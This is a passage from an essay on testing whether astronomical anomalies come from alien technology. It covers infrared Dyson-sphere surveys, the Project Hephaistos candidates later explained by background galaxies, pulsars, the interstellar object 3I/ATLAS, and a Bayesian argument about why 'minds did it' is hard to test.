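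Counting stars by colour is a weak test, though. Suppose theory predicts 10,000 red giants in some region, but astronomers are unsure when the region's stars formed, so the figure is reliable only to within 5%. Civilisations could have stopped 400 stars from swelling without anyone noticing. If astronomers counted only 8,000 red giants, they would first suspect a mistake about when the stars formed, because such a mistake would produce the same shortfall.

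### Waste heat

In 1960 Dyson proposed a more direct test. He supposed that an advanced civilisation would want more energy and surround its star with structures to collect the light. Astronomers call these structures a Dyson sphere, although they could be a loose swarm covering only part of the star.

Whatever a civilisation uses the starlight for, it eventually has to give off as much energy as it absorbs, mostly as heat, apart from what it stores or beams away. A surface at temperature T, in kelvin, glows most strongly at a wavelength of about

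2,900/T

micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The Sun's surface, at 5,800 kelvin, glows most strongly at 0.5 micrometres, which is visible light. Collectors at 300 kelvin would do so at about 10 micrometres, in the infrared. If the collectors absorb a fraction γ of the starlight, a distant observer sees the star dimmed to 1 − γ of its normal brightness, together with an infrared glow that carries γ of the star's power.

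This test assumes only that a civilisation uses a large share of a star's light and releases the energy at a temperature our telescopes can detect. Either assumption could be wrong. Landauer's limit gives engineers a reason to run computers cold, and very cold collectors radiate at wavelengths that most surveys do not cover. Sleeping civilisations like those Sandberg and colleagues imagined would give off almost nothing.

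In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), Griffith, Jason Wright and others used data from WISE, an infrared space telescope, to look for civilisations that use the light of whole galaxies. They surveyed about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could be above 50%, and dust can produce the same glow. One of the 50, Arp 220, is a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and newborn stars.

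If a fraction f of all galaxies were above the 85% level, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100,000 would be

(1 − f)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

If more than about 1 in 33,000 galaxies had a civilisation that takes nearly all of the galaxy's light, the survey would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. Such civilisations are therefore rare or absent, at least among galaxies like those in the survey. The survey could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

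### Seven candidates

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or nearly 1,000 light-years. They narrowed the list as follows:

1. About 320,000 of the stars had detections in WISE's images at 12 and 22 micrometres, where a Dyson sphere would stand out.
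2. The researchers compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars with partial Dyson spheres. The models had temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin and γ of at least 0.1. About 11,000 stars matched a model closely.
3. A neural network, trained on images that the researchers had sorted by eye, removed stars in dusty clouds. Further checks removed stars that seemed young, varied in brightness or had unreliable distances. This left 5,137.
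4. Only 368 of these had clear enough infrared signals.
5. The researchers looked at the images of all 368. In 328 cases the infrared light was mixed with that of another object, and 33 more had dusty surroundings or irregular shapes.

The seven remaining stars were all M dwarfs, which are small, cool and red. A closer fit gave their supposed spheres temperatures between 100 and 275 kelvin, with γ between about 0.03 and 0.16. Suazo and colleagues did not claim to have found Dyson spheres. They noted that their model is mathematically identical to one for a thin disc of warm dust, so brightness measurements alone could not tell the two apart, although such discs are very rare around M dwarfs.

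A third possibility was that the infrared light came from something far behind the stars. WISE blurs each point of light into a spot about 6 arcseconds wide at a wavelength of 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds wide at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a star and a distant galaxy can merge into one spot. Some galaxies contain a giant black hole surrounded by hot dust, which makes them bright in the infrared and almost invisible otherwise. Such an alignment is unlikely for any one star, but the search covered many stars. If one in a million had such a galaxy behind it, a sample of five million would contain about five.

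In 2024, radio astronomers noticed radio sources close to three of the seven Project Hephaistos Dyson sphere candidates, the first evidence that background galaxies might explain some of them. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, examined one of these sources in detail and found that it was the active core of a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

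In 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope observed two candidates with no radio source, D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that a galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star, billions of light-years behind it. Candidate D's star supplies about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15. At that star's distance, one arcsecond corresponds to more than 200 times the Earth–Sun distance. A Dyson sphere or dust disc as warm as the models required would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of the star, too close to appear separately in the telescope's images. The separate infrared source therefore ruled out both explanations.

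In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other candidates by measuring whether the infrared light was centred on the star and searching older images for faint neighbours. The table combines their results with those for candidates D, E and G.

| Candidate | Evidence of a background object | Strength |
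|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds from the star | Suggestive |
| B | Radio source about 2.6 arcseconds away, in line with the infrared light | Strong |
| C | Faint object, probably a galaxy, 3.6 arcseconds away, in line with the infrared light | Strong |
| D | Galaxy seen by the Webb telescope | Settled |
| E | Galaxy seen by the Webb telescope | Settled |
| F | Slight shift in the position of the infrared light | Ambiguous |
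| G | Active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away | Settled |

In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars themselves have masses, sizes and surface gravities that are normal for M dwarfs. Those whose spectra they took show no convincing signs of youth.

Candidate D looked like one of the cleanest candidates in the older data, because its infrared light was no further off-centre than that of ordinary stars. The older telescopes could not separate the galaxy from the star because the two were too close together in the sky. Candidate F could have a similarly hidden natural explanation, so the lack of a visible one is weak evidence for a Dyson sphere.

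### A regular pulse and an interstellar visitor

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, found a radio source that pulsed every 1.34 seconds. She and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, knew of no natural object that did this, and half-jokingly labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men". They ruled out interference from Earth, since the source kept its place among the stars. Hewish then tested whether the pulses came from a transmitter on a planet. If they did, they would arrive slightly early and then slightly late as the planet went round its star. He found only the variation that the Earth's own motion causes.

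That did not exclude a transmitter drifting in space, but in December Bell found a second pulsing source in another part of the sky. Two unconnected civilisations were unlikely to send such similar signals, but a kind of star would have many members. In 1968 the astrophysicist Thomas Gold argued that the sources were spinning neutron stars, the tiny, dense remains of exploded stars, and predicted that they would gradually slow down. Observers soon found a pulsar in the Crab Nebula that was doing so. The discovery settled the matter because it supported a specific natural explanation as well as counting against an artificial one.

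The other case is 3I/ATLAS, which a telescope in Chile discovered in July 2025. It is the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. NASA says it is a comet. Telescopes detected a cloud of dust around it and gases including carbon dioxide and water vapour, and its slight departures from a purely gravitational path are consistent with the push of escaping gas.

Soon after the object was discovered, Avi Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard, and two colleagues suggested that it might be technology, though they described their paper as largely an exercise and thought the object was by far most likely a comet. They noted that its path lies within 5 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit and that it travels in the opposite direction to the planets. A randomly oriented path has about a 0.2% chance of meeting both conditions. Loeb later pointed to other oddities, such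 as a jet of dust pointing towards the Sun and gas with a lot of nickel but little iron.

The dust and gas are strong evidence for a comet, since comets have both and a spacecraft has no obvious need for either. Loeb's idea would have gained support if the object had changed course in a way that escaping gas could not explain, or had sent out an artificial radio signal. Radio astronomers listened for such a signal and found none. An unusual mixture of gases is weaker evidence for his idea, because astronomers have seen only two other interstellar objects and don't know what is normal for them.

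### Why "minds did it" is hard to test

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows how far an observation E should change someone's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | minds) / P(E | nature)

The prior odds are the odds of an artificial origin before observing E. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of E if minds were responsible divided by its probability if they were not.

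An astronomer can calculate P(E | minds), the probability of the evidence if minds are responsible, for a Dyson sphere of a stated size and temperature. The sphere should dim its star by a certain amount, and its infrared light should come from the star's position. An infrared source 200 times too far from the star would have a probability of practically zero if the sphere existed, so astronomers could use the Webb telescope to rule the sphere out.

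"Minds did it" on its own gives no such figure. What minds would do depends on their goals, so the probability is an average over every goal G they might have:

P(E | minds) = Σ P(E | G) · P(G | minds)

Anyone who sees an anomaly can always think of a goal that would make it likely, such as builders wanting to look like a galaxy. That goal makes P(E | G), the probability of the anomaly given the goal, equal to 1. But the explanation is plausible only if the goal itself is probable, and nobody knows how goals are distributed among civilisations.

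The path of 3I/ATLAS shows how much this matters. If all artificial objects were probes sent to tour the planets, and such probes always followed a path like this one, the alignment would multiply the odds of an artificial origin by 500 (1 divided by 0.002). Suppose instead that only one artificial object in a hundred is such a probe, and the rest arrive from random directions. P(E | minds) is then

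0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.012

and the alignment multiplies the odds by only 6. If the prior odds were one in a million, they would rise to six in a million.

Loeb and his colleagues also picked out the alignment after they had seen the path. If there are 100 independent features that somebody might find striking, and an object has a 0.2% chance of having each one, it has an 18% chance of having at least one. It would be fairer to state in advance what an artificial object should look like, and then test for that.

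Astronomers generally presume that an anomaly is natural until they have excluded the natural explanations. The record supports this rule, since pulsars turned out to be natural even though nobody had observed a neutron star before. But astronomers who apply the rule strictly could miss real signs of minds, because nobody can list every natural process and it is always possible to appeal to an undiscovered one. "Some unknown natural process did it" is as vague as "minds did it", and neither explanation gives the anomaly a definite likelihood.

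The rule also affects what a search can find. Suazo and colleagues rejected stars of varying brightness, since many of these are young and dusty. They acknowledged that this would also reject a real Dyson swarm with collectors large enough to make its star flicker as they passed in front of it. Their first set of models would also have missed the civilisation in Harry's simulation, which uses about 1% of the Sun's output, a tenth of the smallest γ in those models.

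Presuming a natural cause does the least harm when astronomers use it to decide what to check first. They can look for background galaxies before they look for signs of engineering, and keep a list of the cases that remain unexplained. If they count unexplained cases as natural, they will never find engineering, even if it is common.

### If the laws themselves were artificial

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem's story "The New Cosmogony" (1971) takes the form of a Nobel Prize lecture. The lecturer proposes that the oldest civilisations have changed the laws of physics, and that what we call natural law is the present state of a game between them. He argues that we see no engineering because we take all of it for nature. In a 2016 essay, "Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?", the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf similarly speculated that very advanced life might have become indistinguishable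 from physics, and might for instance exist in dark matter.

If the idea is only that minds produced the laws we observe, no present observation can test it, because it makes the same predictions as those laws. Experiments therefore leave its odds unchanged. Observations could test a version in which the minds are still adjusting the laws, and the ancient natural reactor in Gabon that Dyson cited is evidence against rapid changes in nuclear forces. But a supporter could reply that the minds finished long ago. Someone who believed this would forecast the Sun with the same equations as everyone else, and would need to know the minds' aims to predict whether those equations will change.

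### What the lack of visible engineering supports

Tipler went much further, concluding from the lack of evidence that there is no other intelligent life in our Galaxy or its neighbours. He argued that a species could send out a single probe able to copy itself using material from asteroids, and that the probe's descendants would reach every star in the Galaxy within 100 million years, even with present-day rockets. Almost any motive would be enough to launch one. Astronomers have also never seen a galaxy being taken apart.

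We have found no alien probes or dismantled galaxies, but what we can infer from this depends on the goals civilisations have. It is strong evidence against civilisations that would expand without limit, which selection might favour, but weak evidence against those that stay at home or use little energy. We could also have missed a small, inactive probe among the asteroids.

The searches support the more modest conclusion that large-scale intervention was rare in the part of the universe astronomers have examined, at the time the light they see left it. An earlier Project Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars found that, in the most favourable case, fewer than about 1 in 100,000 could have partial Dyson spheres. The limit was weaker for spheres that were more distant, less complete or at temperatures that WISE detects less well.

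For distant galaxies, the delay matters. If a civilisation starts to expand at speed v from a distance d, we can see it coming only for a time of

d/v − d/c

before it arrives. For a civilisation a billion light-years away that expands at half the speed of light, this is a billion years. At 99% of the speed of light, it is only about 10 million. Fast expansion could therefore be under way in many places without being visible from here.

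The future may also differ from the past, as Ćirković argued. Deutsch observed that at least ten times as much history may still lie ahead as has passed. Technology on Earth has existed for a tiny fraction of the Sun's life, and the same could be true of any other recent civilisation.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 refers to the share of stars that have large collectors around them now, so astronomers also cannot use it as the probability that somebody will alter the Sun. Most of the stars counted may never have had anyone nearby, whereas the Sun already has a civilisation beside it, with about five billion years to act.
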